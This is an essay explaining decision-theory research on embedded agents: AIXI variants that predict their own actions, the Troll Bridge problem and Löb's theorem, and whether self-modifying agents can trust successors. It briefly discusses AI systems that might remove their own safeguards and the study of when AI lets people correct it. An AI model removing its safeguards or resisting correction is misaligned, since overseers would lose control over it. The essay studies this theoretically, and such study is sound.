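Here ξ is AIXI's weighted average of all the environments. The double bar means that the actions are free inputs, so AIXI assigns probabilities to percepts given its actions but not to the actions themselves. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, like Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

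Suppose AIXI walks along the cliff with a faulty motor that makes some of its steps random, and its history records the steps it executed. In that history, going right always moves it right and going down at the edge always ends in a fall, so it learns that the grid works normally. Each maximum in the formula assumes that AIXI will execute the best action at that point, so it walks along the edge, as Q-learning does. More falls won't change this, because each one follows a recorded step down, which AIXI already expected to end in a fall. The only sign of a fault is that AIXI never selected that step, and it doesn't compare its record with its policy.

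If the history records the step that AIXI selected, AIXI can learn from the falls. A program can easily describe a grid in which "right" sometimes leads over the edge, so AIXI considers that environment from the beginning. After enough falls, AIXI will give that environment most of the weight and plan around the fault.

When the history records AIXI's selections, an execution error becomes a fact about the environment, but a reasoning fault does not. Suppose an action would overheat the machine and corrupt AIXI's later calculations. The history would record the corrupted selections, but AIXI plans by taking a maximum at every later step, as if it will always make the best selection. It therefore overlooks the main reason not to overheat the machine.

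### Predicting one's own actions

An agent could notice this danger if it predicted its own actions as it predicts everything else. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how such an agent could plan over many steps. The agent's model μ gives probabilities to percepts and to its own actions, and a hidden state *s*, such as a damaged circuit, may influence both. The paper requires the model to give every action a nonzero probability in every hidden state, because the agent couldn't condition on an action with probability zero.

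They acknowledge that this fits awkwardly with the agent's policy, which always selects one definite action. They also note that the environment might alter the agent's program so that it takes actions it had not planned. But they assume the model is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent, and concentrate on how the agent should plan.

EDT has two natural extensions to a series of choices, which differ in what the agent conditions on besides the history so far, *h*.

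| Theory | What the agent believes about the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | *μ*(*s* given *h* and the next action) |
| Policy-evidential | *μ*(*s* given *h* and its whole plan) |
| Causal | *μ*(*s* given *h*) |

CDT has only one extension, because Everitt and colleagues prove that setting the whole plan from outside gives the same prediction for the next percept as setting only the next action. Actions that the agent sets provide no evidence. But all three agents treat past actions as evidence, so even a causal agent that has lurched to the right several times will begin to suspect that its wiring is faulty.

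Their example of the difference is a parasite that makes people more likely to pet kittens and also makes them ill. A doctor can test for it and remove it for a fee. Suppose that half of all people have the parasite, that a kitten turns up half the time, and that 80 percent of infected people would pet it, against 20 percent of the others. (These numbers are illustrative.) A policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten. The chance that an infected person's behaviour fits this plan is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and for an uninfected person it is 0.9. So

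$$P(\text{parasite} \mid \text{plan}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 40\%$$

The plan has reduced its estimate of the risk from 50 to 40 percent before any kitten has appeared. If the illness costs 10 and the doctor charges 4.5, the agent now stays at home. The action-evidential agent still puts the risk at 50 percent because it hasn't met a kitten yet, so it sees the doctor. The causal agent sees the doctor too, and would pet the kitten.

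If the parasite were a hardware fault and the doctor a diagnostic test, the policy-evidential agent would skip the test because it had resolved not to show the symptoms. This seems worse than Eve's mistake, because she misjudged only one choice, while this agent turns down a way to find out whether it is faulty.

Whether the causal agent chooses sensibly depends on what its modeller puts in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can always merge the hidden states into one, treating all the remaining uncertainty as chance, without changing the probability of any observable history. The evidential agents then behave as before, but the causal agent becomes equivalent to the action-evidential one because it has no separate hidden state to hold fixed. So a causal agent whose model treats cosmic rays as noise in the link between actions and outcomes would turn down the $100,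 as Eve does. Everitt and colleagues say no general principle determines what belongs in the hidden state.

### Joint AIXI

A version of AIXI that predicts its own actions has nobody to draw its model for it. Wyeth and Hutter call the most direct version joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that generate the entire history, actions included. When it considers an action *a* after the history *h*, it gives hypothesis *i* the weight

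$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\, \nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\, \nu_j(ha)}$$

where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the hypothesis's initial weight and *ν*<sub>*i*</sub>(*ha*) is the probability that it gives to the history followed by that action. In ordinary AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts. In joint AIXI it also gains weight by predicting the action under consideration, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as a kind of evidential decision theory.

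At the fork in the path, suppose damage is ten times as likely as a good reason to make joint AIXI go right. Considering the right turn then raises joint AIXI's estimate that it is damaged to about 91 percent, as before, but ordinary AIXI's estimate doesn't change. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it is prone to faults, but it also treats a fault as the most likely explanation of any action it doesn't expect to take.

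Wyeth and Hutter also examine whether joint AIXI learns how its environment works. AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can describe, so strictly speaking, none of joint AIXI's hypotheses describes it as working correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as if an opponent had chosen them.

Their negative result uses about the simplest environment possible, one that repeats each action back as the percept. They adapt a 2011 theorem on predicting parts of a sequence when an opponent chooses the rest, and show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole series of correct echoes shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability for correct echoes never falls below a fixed positive number, whatever the actions. Joint AIXI therefore lacks this guarantee, although no computer program could produce the sequence of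 actions on which it fails.

Wyeth and Hutter's positive result depends on rescaling the probabilities in joint AIXI's mixture so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1, since a program may stop producing output, and the remainder is in effect the probability that the history ends. If a program can compute the responses of a deterministic environment and the interaction never ends, the rescaled mixture's probability for the correct next percept approaches 1, whatever the actions. The echoing environment meets these conditions, so the original mixture's mistake there must be that it keeps giving too much probability to the history ending, rather than to the wrong echo.

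Nobody knows whether a similar result holds for environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. The cliff grid with a faulty motor involves chance if the history records the actions the agent selects. If the history records the steps executed, the grid is deterministic and the theorem applies, so the rescaled joint AIXI would learn how the grid works however often the motor failed. Nobody has shown that it would also learn how often the motor fails, because these results concern only percepts. They are also a poor guide to how joint AIXI would behave, because when it chooses its own actions, it may never produce the sequences that cause trouble.

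*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents joint AIXI as an illustration of the difficulty, not a solution. Letting the agent's policy and its environment depend on each other is an improvement, because the environment may contain other agents that reason in the same way. But joint AIXI's hypotheses probably still can't describe its own choices, because those choices are too hard to compute.

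### When the agent is among its own hypotheses

Self-AIXI, which Hutter and other colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment, but treats the two as independent. Wyeth and Hutter's calculations show that if the initial weight of each combined hypothesis is the weight of a policy multiplied by the weight of an environment, then how well a hypothesis predicts an action affects only the agent's beliefs about its policy. Its beliefs about the environment are essentially the same as ordinary AIXI's, so it can predict its own actions without treating them as evidence about the world. Self-AIXI also looks only one step ahead and relies on its estimate of each action's value given how it expects to behave later, much as Sarsa does. It could therefore learn to keep away from the cliff even if its history recorded the steps it executed.

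Assuming independence prevents the agent from representing a cause that affects both its actions and its surroundings. If a power surge made the agent go right and also set fire to the building, the agent would have to treat the two events as unrelated.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI developed in 2015. It gives the hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about what programs with access to the same oracle will do. The agent's hypotheses can then cover its own behaviour, so it can learn about itself as it learns about anything else, and there is no longer a reason to treat its actions as an opponent's. A program that keeps revising its answers can also approximate some reflective oracles, which makes reflective AIXI easier to approximate than AIXI has so far been shown to be. Its main limitation is that it still assumes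 unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know how it would treat changes to its own program.

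## Troll Bridge: acting as evidence that one's reasoning is unsound

AIXI plans as though it will always reason correctly, so it can't foresee a fault in its own reasoning. An agent that reasons by proof can consider such a fault, because it can state in its formal language that its axioms are inconsistent. In the Troll Bridge problem, this ability misleads the agent. It proves that it would cross a certain bridge only if its axioms were inconsistent, so it refuses to cross, even though the bridge is safe.

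### The proof

Abram Demski describes the problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent has to get past a stream. Wading is worth 0, and crossing the bridge safely is worth 10. But if the agent crosses the bridge "for a dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it, which is worth −10. In the first version, the agent counts as crossing for a dumb reason if its axioms, those of Peano Arithmetic (PA), are inconsistent.

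```
Universe:
    if Agent crosses:
        if PA proves a contradiction, pay -10
        otherwise pay 10
    if Agent wades, pay 0

Agent:
    for each payoff x in the order 10, 0, -10:
        if PA proves "if Agent crosses, the payoff is x", cross
        if PA proves "if Agent wades, the payoff is x", wade
```

Under Demski's rule, the agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. This program is one way to implement that rule. Because the search starts from the highest payoff, the agent plays chicken in Benson-Tilsen's sense and is safe from the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem.

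Hardly anyone doubts that PA is consistent, so the agent would be safe crossing the bridge, but it wades instead. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays 10 or a proof that crossing pays 0. (Wading provably pays 0, so the search never gets as far as −10.)
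4. PA therefore proves that crossing pays −10 and also that it pays something else. Both can't be true of an agent that crosses, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. An "if" sentence with a false first half is true, so PA also proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is 10". That is the first sentence the agent looks for. PA can check that the proof exists and that the program then crosses, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
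6. PA has now proved a contradiction. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
7. So if PA proves P, then P is true. This follows from the two programs, and PA can prove it.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

In steps 3 to 6, the agent reasons from "I cross" to "my axioms are inconsistent", supposing that P is provable. Step 8 removes that supposition. Crossing yields −10 only if PA is inconsistent, so by proving P, the agent also proves "if I cross, my axioms are inconsistent".

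So the agent never crosses if PA is consistent. To cross, it would need a proof that crossing yields 10 or 0, which together with P would produce the contradiction in steps 4 and 5. It does find a proof that wading yields 0, so it wades.

A reader called Stuart worried that Demski's version of the argument applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The steps above avoid this by dropping that supposition before applying the theorem. Stuart also worried that the result depends on what the agent does when it finds no useful proof. If it crossed by default, step 3 would fail. Demski answers that an agent's good sense shouldn't depend on such a detail, and that the troll could also blow up the bridge if the agent crosses by default. He admits that this changes the complaint. The agent no longer reasons as if it controlled whether arithmetic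 is consistent, but it still rejects an action because taking it would be a sign of insanity.

### A fault in the reasons for acting

Eve could allow for the cosmic ray by asking what to expect if she *decided* on the $100, because the ray struck only after she decided. The agent at the bridge can't use this solution because it always does what its program selects. Its decision to cross is therefore as much a sign of inconsistency as the crossing itself.

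Norman's driver could also trust his own explanation of his slip, but this agent couldn't trust its own explanation for crossing. If it crossed, it would have a proof that crossing was the best option, and the existence of that proof would show that its reasoning was unsound.

Eisenstat found the underlying example while testing an idea about how to imagine untaken actions. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* traces the idea to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where participants called it the "trolljecture". Roughly, if a system has a short proof that action A leads to B, and any proof that A leads to something else is much longer, then B would really happen if the agent did A. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat gives an agent a safe option worth 5 and a risky one worth 10 if Peano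 arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes the risky option only if PA proves that it pays 10. But PA proves that the risky option pays 0, and if PA is consistent, it has no proof that the option pays anything else. The trolljecture then implies that the agent would really get 0 by taking the risky option, although anyone who believes PA is consistent would expect 10.

Eisenstat places the mistake at the equivalent of step 3, where the argument goes from the agent's act back to the proof search that must have produced it. He calls this "causally backwards". The search causes the act, and a person who wonders what would happen if she acted differently doesn't normally revise her view of the causes. But the step is logically valid, and he notes that logic has no good counterpart of Pearl's *do* operator for separating an act from the computation that produces it.

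Demski has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, an internal defect pushes the agent towards an action and also causes harm, and the agent avoids the action as if that would protect it from the defect. He attributes the resemblance to how the agent evaluates actions. The agent adds "I cross" to its axioms and sees what follows, which treats the action as an observation, as evidential decision theory (EDT) does.

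### Assuming consistency

The agent refuses to cross because it can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. Adding an axiom that rules this out seems like a natural fix. Whether it works depends on which axioms the new one covers and which ones the troll checks.

| Agent's axioms | Axioms the troll checks | What the agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | Wades | 0 |
| PA and "PA is consistent" | PA | Crosses | 10 |
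| PA and "PA is consistent" | All the agent's axioms | Wades | 0 |
| PA and "all my axioms, including this one, are consistent" | All the agent's axioms | Crosses | −10 |

In the second row, the agent proves in one step that crossing yields 10. The proof relies on an assumption that the agent can't check, and if PA were inconsistent, the agent would walk onto the bridge and be blown up.

The original problem returns in the third row. The enlarged theory can't prove its own consistency either, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states in general form. The eight steps remain valid with the new axioms in place of PA. Adding an axiom that the enlarged theory is consistent would only produce a larger theory with the same problem.

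In the last row, the agent tries to avoid this by adopting an axiom stating that its theory, including the axiom itself, is sound. A theory with such an axiom proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. It therefore proves every statement, including that crossing yields 10. The agent crosses, and the troll blows up the bridge because the agent's theory is inconsistent.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* suggests putting the assumption of consistency elsewhere, outside the agent's logic. The agent can't prove that its logic is consistent, but it must believe so to rely on the logic at all. Mathematicians treat arithmetic in roughly this way. However, the belief doesn't get the agent across the bridge, because the agent's program acts only on proofs. If the program also acted on the belief, the belief would become part of the reasoning that the troll inspects.

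Some readers of later retellings object that the proof already relies on the agent's consistency. On their view, the agent can't get from "crossing provably pays −10" to "crossing pays −10" without assuming that its logic is consistent, which it can't prove, so the argument fails at this step. One retelling invited the objection by invoking the agent's consistency here, and its author later reworded the passage. The eight steps contain no such assumption. Inconsistency enters at step 6 as a conclusion from the two suppositions, and it makes the troll act.

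Step 7 establishes "if P is provable, then P is true" for a single sentence P, by examining two programs. A related objection is that any system that accepts this principle must be inconsistent, but that applies to a system that accepts it for every sentence. Only someone outside the problem who wants to predict that the agent will wade needs to assume that its axioms are consistent, because an agent with inconsistent axioms would cross.

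### An agent that weighs the risk

Demski doesn't blame the first agent for wading. It acts only on what it can prove, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe. What he criticises is its certainty that the bridge would have blown up. An agent with probabilities should do better. If it is 99 percent sure that its reasoning is sound, crossing should be worth

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-10) = 9.8$$

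For the second version, Demski supposes that the agent gives probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and 0 to whatever its logic refutes. The agent decides as follows:

1. If it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses.
2. If it gives wading probability 0, it wades.
3. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and it wades if they are equal.

The first two lines restate the chicken rule for probabilities. Crossing because of the first line is now the dumb reason, since an agent with sound reasoning would not cross after being certain that it won't. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for this reason.

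Let P again be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10", and suppose that P is provable. The agent is then certain of P, so crossing has an expected utility of −10 and wading has 0. If it crosses anyway, it must have used the first line, since crossing didn't look better, so the troll blows up the bridge and P is true. The agent's logic can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent becomes certain that crossing would have a payoff of −10, and it wades.

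This happens however confident the agent is in its reasoning. Let δ be the probability it gives to crossing for the dumb reason. The proof has left no probability for crossing for a good one, so

$$P(\text{blown up} \mid \text{crosses}) = \frac{\delta}{\delta + 0} = 1$$

This is the same fraction that led the agent to go left at the fork in the path. The zero was an assumption in that example, since a sound agent never went right. Troll Bridge allows the agent to cross for a good reason, and the zero comes from Löb's theorem instead.

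The size of the danger makes no difference either. Demski points out that the agent would still wade if the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10. With that payoff, even an agent that gave itself only a one-in-a-million chance of being sound should cross, since that chance of gaining 10 is worth ten times the loss it risks. The agent wades because it treats the explosion as certain if it crosses, not because it weighs the risk too cautiously.

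Changing how the agent breaks ties doesn't solve the problem. If it crossed whenever the two actions looked equally good, the troll could count that as a dumb reason too, and the proof would still work.

### Crossing to find out

An agent that refused to cross could test its belief by crossing now and then. This kind of exploration corrected the agents that kept taking the $5 in Garrabrant's betting market. But an agent that crosses at random isn't crossing because it's a good idea, so the troll counts the crossing as dumb. Demski argues that this fits the original problem, because exploration is closely related to the chicken rule. An agent may take an action when it has proved that it won't, when it gives the action probability 0, when it gives the action a probability below some small epsilon, or at random with probability epsilon. Each rule is a small change from the one before, and each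 makes the agent do something that it didn't choose by judging the consequences.

The proof adapts easily. Suppose that in some round the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. If it crosses in that round, it is either exploring or following its chicken rule, and the troll punishes both. So a proof that crossing is bad would again make crossing bad. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing is bad.

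Suppose the agent explores in 10 rounds out of 1,000 and crosses in half of those. If it also crosses in the other 990 rounds, it earns 9,900 from them and loses 50 to the troll. If it wades in the other 990, it just loses the 50. The wading agent's experience also comes to match the proof, because the troll punishes every crossing it still makes.

Demski expects the same of agents that get their beliefs from a logical inductor's betting market. Such an agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 in nearly every round, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) sketched this argument two years before he described the problem at length, judging by the date of the follow-up discussion. It proposed using the market's early beliefs to select a policy for responding to its later ones. This handles several other problems, but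 in Troll Bridge it only delays the refusal to cross, because even the early beliefs must improve over the rounds and will eventually reflect the proof.

This is the least secure of the results. Demski wrote that he had not checked the sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested considering a trader who starts with 90 percent of the market's wealth and wants the agent to cross. Demski replied that if the market becomes certain of a statement as soon as it is proved, this trader loses its money at once. He thought a market that only approaches certainty would probably behave much the same way, but could see how the difference might block the proof.

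A simpler learner, like the cliff-walking agents that learned from rewards and proved nothing about themselves, can learn to cross if it starts out optimistic about the bridge. It then crosses in nearly every round and does well. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring, gets blown up every time and stays pessimistic. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski uses this to set two conditions for a genuine Troll Bridge problem. The agent must refuse to cross whatever it believed at the start, and it must still seem that it could cross safely. A troll that blew up everyone without a record of successful crossings would meet only the first condition. Nobody could ever build up a record, so refusing to cross would be reasonable.

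### Whether the refusal is sane

A reader called Gurkenglas thinks the first agent's reasoning looks sane when put in plain English. In this version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That would require proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. So the bridge would blow up, and the agent had better not cross.

Each step is correct for an agent with that program. Demski accepts the summary and finds the reasoning neither obviously pathological nor obviously sane. He objects that an agent should work out an action's consequences before presuming that only a lunatic would take it. Otherwise the agent may avoid the action only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the agent avoids it.

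In his example, a chess player can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the combination. She concludes that if she made the move she would miss the checkmate, so she doesn't make it. She treats the move as evidence that she is a poor player, and rejects it for that reason.

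Gurkenglas replied that this can be sensible. If a player has only some evidence that the sacrifice works, she may be right to rely on the rule that sacrifices usually fail. Her skill may also vary from day to day. On a bad day she should avoid moves that look brilliant to a bad player, and she can work this out in advance.

Demski conceded both points and allowed that the reasoning at the bridge would make sense if it were of this kind. He still held the narrower claim that a player shouldn't expect to blunder after a move if her only reason for calling the move stupid is that she expects to blunder after it.

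Some illustrative numbers help to separate the two cases. Suppose that the player has an off day one day in ten. On an off day she offers her queen in 20 percent of her games, and on a good day in 1 percent. Then

$$P(\text{off day} \mid \text{offers queen}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 69\%$$

If the 1 percent is low because sacrifices seldom work, it reflects a fact about chess that she should take seriously. But it may be low because on good days she talks herself out of sound sacrifices by making this very calculation. If she stopped doing so and offered her queen in 20 percent of her games on good days as well, the probability of an off day, given that she offers her queen, would fall to 10 percent, and she could infer nothing about her form from the move.

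The agent with probabilities is in the second position. It had no independent evidence that crossing was foolish, and it thought its reasoning was probably sound. Its only reason not to cross is a proof that works only because the agent would act on it. Gurkenglas's defence is stronger for the agent that needs proofs, because that agent can never prove the bridge is safe, which gives it an independent reason not to cross. Demski comes close to saying this when he suggests that the argument should focus on the agent with probabilities.

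Another reader proposed that the inference is right for an observer but wrong for the agent. Someone who knows the program and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, just as a friend who saw Eve walk out with $100 should suspect a ray. The agent, while deciding, should consider only what its crossing would cause. Demski agreed. But the agent has only one set of beliefs about its program, and nobody has explained which of them it should set aside while it decides.

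Another defence is that an agent using PA must leave open the possibility that PA is inconsistent, and does nothing wrong if it looks for a certainty that doesn't exist. Demski replies that leaving a possibility open is different from being sure of it. It seems absurd to him for the agent to be certain that the bridge will blow up when, in a sense, it believes this only because it believes it. Agents that reason this way also avoid the bridge and have to wade through streams instead.

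### Limited and uncertain agents

Real agents don't know everything that their axioms imply. Andrew Sauer argued that an agent with a sensible way of handling uncertainty about logic would cross, because it would be confident but not certain of its consistency. Crossing would then have positive expected utility, and acting on that would not be a sign of inconsistency. Demski replied that even an agent uncertain about logic becomes certain of the conclusion once it finds the proof, so its earlier probabilities no longer matter.

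A later, sharper version of the objection is that the argument needs the step "if it is provable that crossing is bad, the agent expects crossing to be bad". This is false of a limited agent, which may not have found the proof. One could replace "provable" with "provable within the agent's search", but a limited search proves only finitely many things, and Löb's theorem applies to systems that can prove infinitely many.

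Demski accepts that "provable" has to mean something the agent can find. He points out that an agent with a limited search can still use PA to reason about itself, and that Andrew Critch has proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The result needs extra assumptions, because a limited search may not find the right proof. Eisenstat's original example suggests that this is not much of an obstacle. If his agent examines only proofs up to some length *n*, the argument that the risky option pays 0 has a length proportional to the logarithm of *n*, so it is well within the limit when *n* is large. PA can still prove that the risky option pays 10. That proof traces the agent's computation to show that it never takes the risky option, and is too long for the agent's search.

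An agent might also avoid the problem by stopping its reasoning early. One reader said that in the agent's place he would reflect that he was generally reasonable, decide to cross, and think no further. Demski answers that this requires the agent to know in advance which thoughts to avoid. The proof is short, so the agent may have found it before it considers stopping. If it stops very early, its other beliefs will still be poor. An agent whose beliefs could depart slightly from the standards of logic would have a better chance. But a bookmaker can make money from such departures, so the agent would have a reason to correct them everywhere except at the bridge, and Demski finds that exception hard to justify.

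### Blocking the argument

The chicken rule was meant to protect agents from spurious proofs, but at the bridge it gives the troll something to punish. Dropping the rule would bring back the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common than Troll Bridge. He thinks it is better to change how the agent evaluates an action.

The proof assumes that an agent which has proved crossing to be bad will not choose to cross. Causal decision theory (CDT) can reject this assumption if it allows an agent to set aside logical as well as physical causes. An agent could have proved "if I cross, the payoff is −10" and still judge that crossing *would* yield 10, because it wouldn't treat the proved sentence as a prediction of what would happen if it crossed. Supposing that P is provable then no longer shows that the agent crossed for a dumb reason, so step 7 fails and Löb's theorem can't be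 applied.

Eisenstat at first took Troll Bridge as an argument for this kind of theory. But an agent whose causal and conditional expectations differ is vulnerable to Demski's Dutch book, and according to Demski, Eisenstat came to accept the Dutch book argument. Demski therefore wants the two expectations to agree in every situation that actually arises, but allows them to differ within a supposition.

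In the bridge case, suppose within the argument that the agent has proved P, that crossing is bad. Its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its causal expectation stays at 10, so it may cross because crossing looks good. The troll then has no reason to object, and the agent gets 10. The argument therefore can't show that a proof of P would make P true. Without a proof of P, both expectations stay at 10, the agent crosses, and the bookmaker finds no difference to exploit.

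The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two expectations would differ under such a supposition. Demski replies that this troll would punish every decision procedure except EDT, and since an EDT agent doesn't cross, obviously no agent should. He has not worked out which rules would make the two expectations agree in practice without forcing them to agree under the supposition. He hopes that an agent could learn its causal expectations from what happens when it acts, so that a long run of safe crossings would outweigh a proof that it would cross only if its reasoning were unsound.

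## Trusting a later self that may err

The agent at the bridge had to judge the reasoning behind a decision it was making at that moment, but agents also have to judge reasoning that hasn't happened yet. Someone who puts off a decision until tomorrow relies on their later self to make it well. A machine that rewrites its own program relies on the new version for everything it does afterwards. In both cases the agent can leave the later decision open or settle it in advance.

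### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that take an action only after proving that it achieves their goal. Suppose that such an agent can hand over to a successor with the same goal, axioms and rule. The agent can't approve the successor on the grounds that it will act only with a proof, even though this rule makes the successor look very safe.

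Let *b* be an action the successor might take, and let P be the sentence "if the successor does *b*, the goal is achieved". The agent would like to argue as follows.

1. The successor's program shows that it does *b* only if P is provable.
2. Suppose that the successor does *b*. Then P is provable.
3. So P is true, and the goal is achieved.

Step 3 fails because it needs the principle □P → P, which by Löb's theorem the agent's system proves only if it already proves P. The agent would therefore have to prove for itself that *b* achieves the goal, and likewise for every other action the successor might take. That defeats the purpose of having a successor that will know more or think for longer.

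Step 3 works if the agent has stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₀ be Peano Arithmetic. Let T₁ add the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, which can approve one in T₁, which can approve one in T₀. Any further successor would need a theory weaker than Peano Arithmetic. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ only postpones this. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the general rule that mathematical systems can prove the soundness only of weaker ones. So a machine that rewrites itself to become more capable would lose some of its mathematics each time.

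One suggested repair would let the agent act on proofs of "if my axioms are consistent, this action achieves the goal". But this has the same weakness as the extra axiom at the bridge, because it only gives the agent and its successor more axioms, and Löb's theorem still applies to the larger set.

A more basic objection is that people predict their own behaviour well enough without proof, and that programmers routinely prove things about programs. Both points are true. An agent may well be able to prove that its successor will never spend more than $100, if the program contains a line that blocks larger payments. But it can't approve the successor on the grounds that it reasons well, which is what it needs to do when it can't follow the successor's reasoning in advance.

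### Settling for probably right

Suppose that an agent can fix its action now for a sure 8, or leave the choice to its later self. The later self will be better informed and can obtain 10, but with probability *e* it errs and obtains 0. Delegating is worth

$$10(1-e) + 0 \times e = 10(1-e)$$

which is more than 8 if *e* is below 0.2. If the later self errs one time in ten, delegating is worth 9. An agent that demanded a proof of getting at least 8 would have to turn this down, since it could not prove that its later self won't err.

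The threshold depends on how bad an error would be. If an error meant losing 1,000 instead of gaining nothing, the agent should delegate only if *e* were below about 0.002. The threshold also depends on whether fixing the action is safe. If the agent's hand may slip with probability *f* when it carries out the fixed action, leaving it with nothing, the fixed action is worth 8(1 − *f*). If the later self's only weakness is the same unsteady hand, *e* equals *f*, and delegating is better as long as *f* is below 1. The agent therefore has a reason to decide early if only the later self would suffer a reasoning fault, but not if the risk is an execution error that would spoil either plan.

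*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. With "P has a probability of at least 99 percent" in place of "P is provable", the theorem would become the claim that if a system proves "if P has a probability of at least 99 percent, P is true", it also proves P.

Armstrong's counterexample takes a contradiction for P. If a system can prove that the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1, it can also prove that a contradiction has a probability below 1 percent. It can then prove the sentence "if the contradiction has a probability of at least 99 percent, it is true", because the first half is provably false, but it doesn't prove the contradiction itself. Its proof that it never gives a contradiction a high probability has no counterpart in Peano Arithmetic,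 which can't prove that it never proves a contradiction.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails for a probabilistic system of this kind. The proof relies on the fact that whatever is provable is provably provable, which would require the system to represent its own probabilities exactly. It can represent them only to within an arbitrarily small margin.

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* concludes that probabilistic self-trust faces no Löbian obstacle, though some cooperation results that relied on Löb's theorem are also lost. But using probabilities does not by itself protect an agent from the theorem. The second agent at Troll Bridge used probabilities, but it was certain of anything its logic proved, so the theorem still affected it through that logic.

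The agent also needs a way to hold beliefs about its own beliefs. A reflective oracle, like the one reflective AIXI uses, would provide this, but Demski points out in *Seeking Collaborators* that no real computer seems able to implement one. The oracle would also make trust too easy, because the agent could foresee everything its successor will do.

### When an agent leaves its later self alone

Armstrong had removed an obstacle, but he had not proved that any particular agent would trust itself. Demski and colleagues set out to do so. They consider an agent that makes a decision at each of two moments. The agent at one moment trusts itself at the other if, given the chance to modify that other self, it doesn't prefer to. Whether it trusts itself therefore depends on which modifications are available. If *e* is 10 percent, the agent above trusts its later self when the alternative is a sure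 8, but not when it could also repair the later self without losing anything.

A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. The properties repeat from one moment to the next, like tiles across a floor. Demski and colleagues care about tiling because an AI system that would remove its own safeguards can't be relied on to stay safe. They also want to use the idea to study when people can trust an AI system and when it would let people correct it.

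Some agents distrust their later selves even though they expect no malfunction. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he pays her $100, but only if she would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After the coin lands heads, paying only loses her $10, so an agent who follows causal or evidential decision theory will refuse. Before the toss, she would therefore like to bind her later self to pay, even though that self will apply the theory perfectly.

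Demski and colleagues avoid this by using updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action she would have wanted to commit to before she observed anything, so she pays the $10. UDT 1.1, the easier of the theory's two versions to prove things about, chooses one plan that covers every possible observation. If the outcome depends only on what the agent does, and not on how she came to do it, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify herself, because for any plan that includes a modification, another plan with the same outward behaviour and no modification is worth just as much.

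Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, leaving no later decision to trust. They want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, under which an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do.

UDT 1.0 comes closer, because it chooses each response separately, but those choices may not be coordinated. Suppose an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases her memory of the choice and asks again, telling her that this is the second time. She gets $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If she thinks it more than two-thirds likely that she presses red on the other occasion, she should press red on this one, even though she would do better to force herself to press green both times.

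The first theorem about UDT 1.0 rules out such traps by assumption. It assumes that if a whole plan is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that plan also looks at least as good when she considers it separately. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, since the agent then trusts her decisions only because the theorem has assumed that she thinks they are good.

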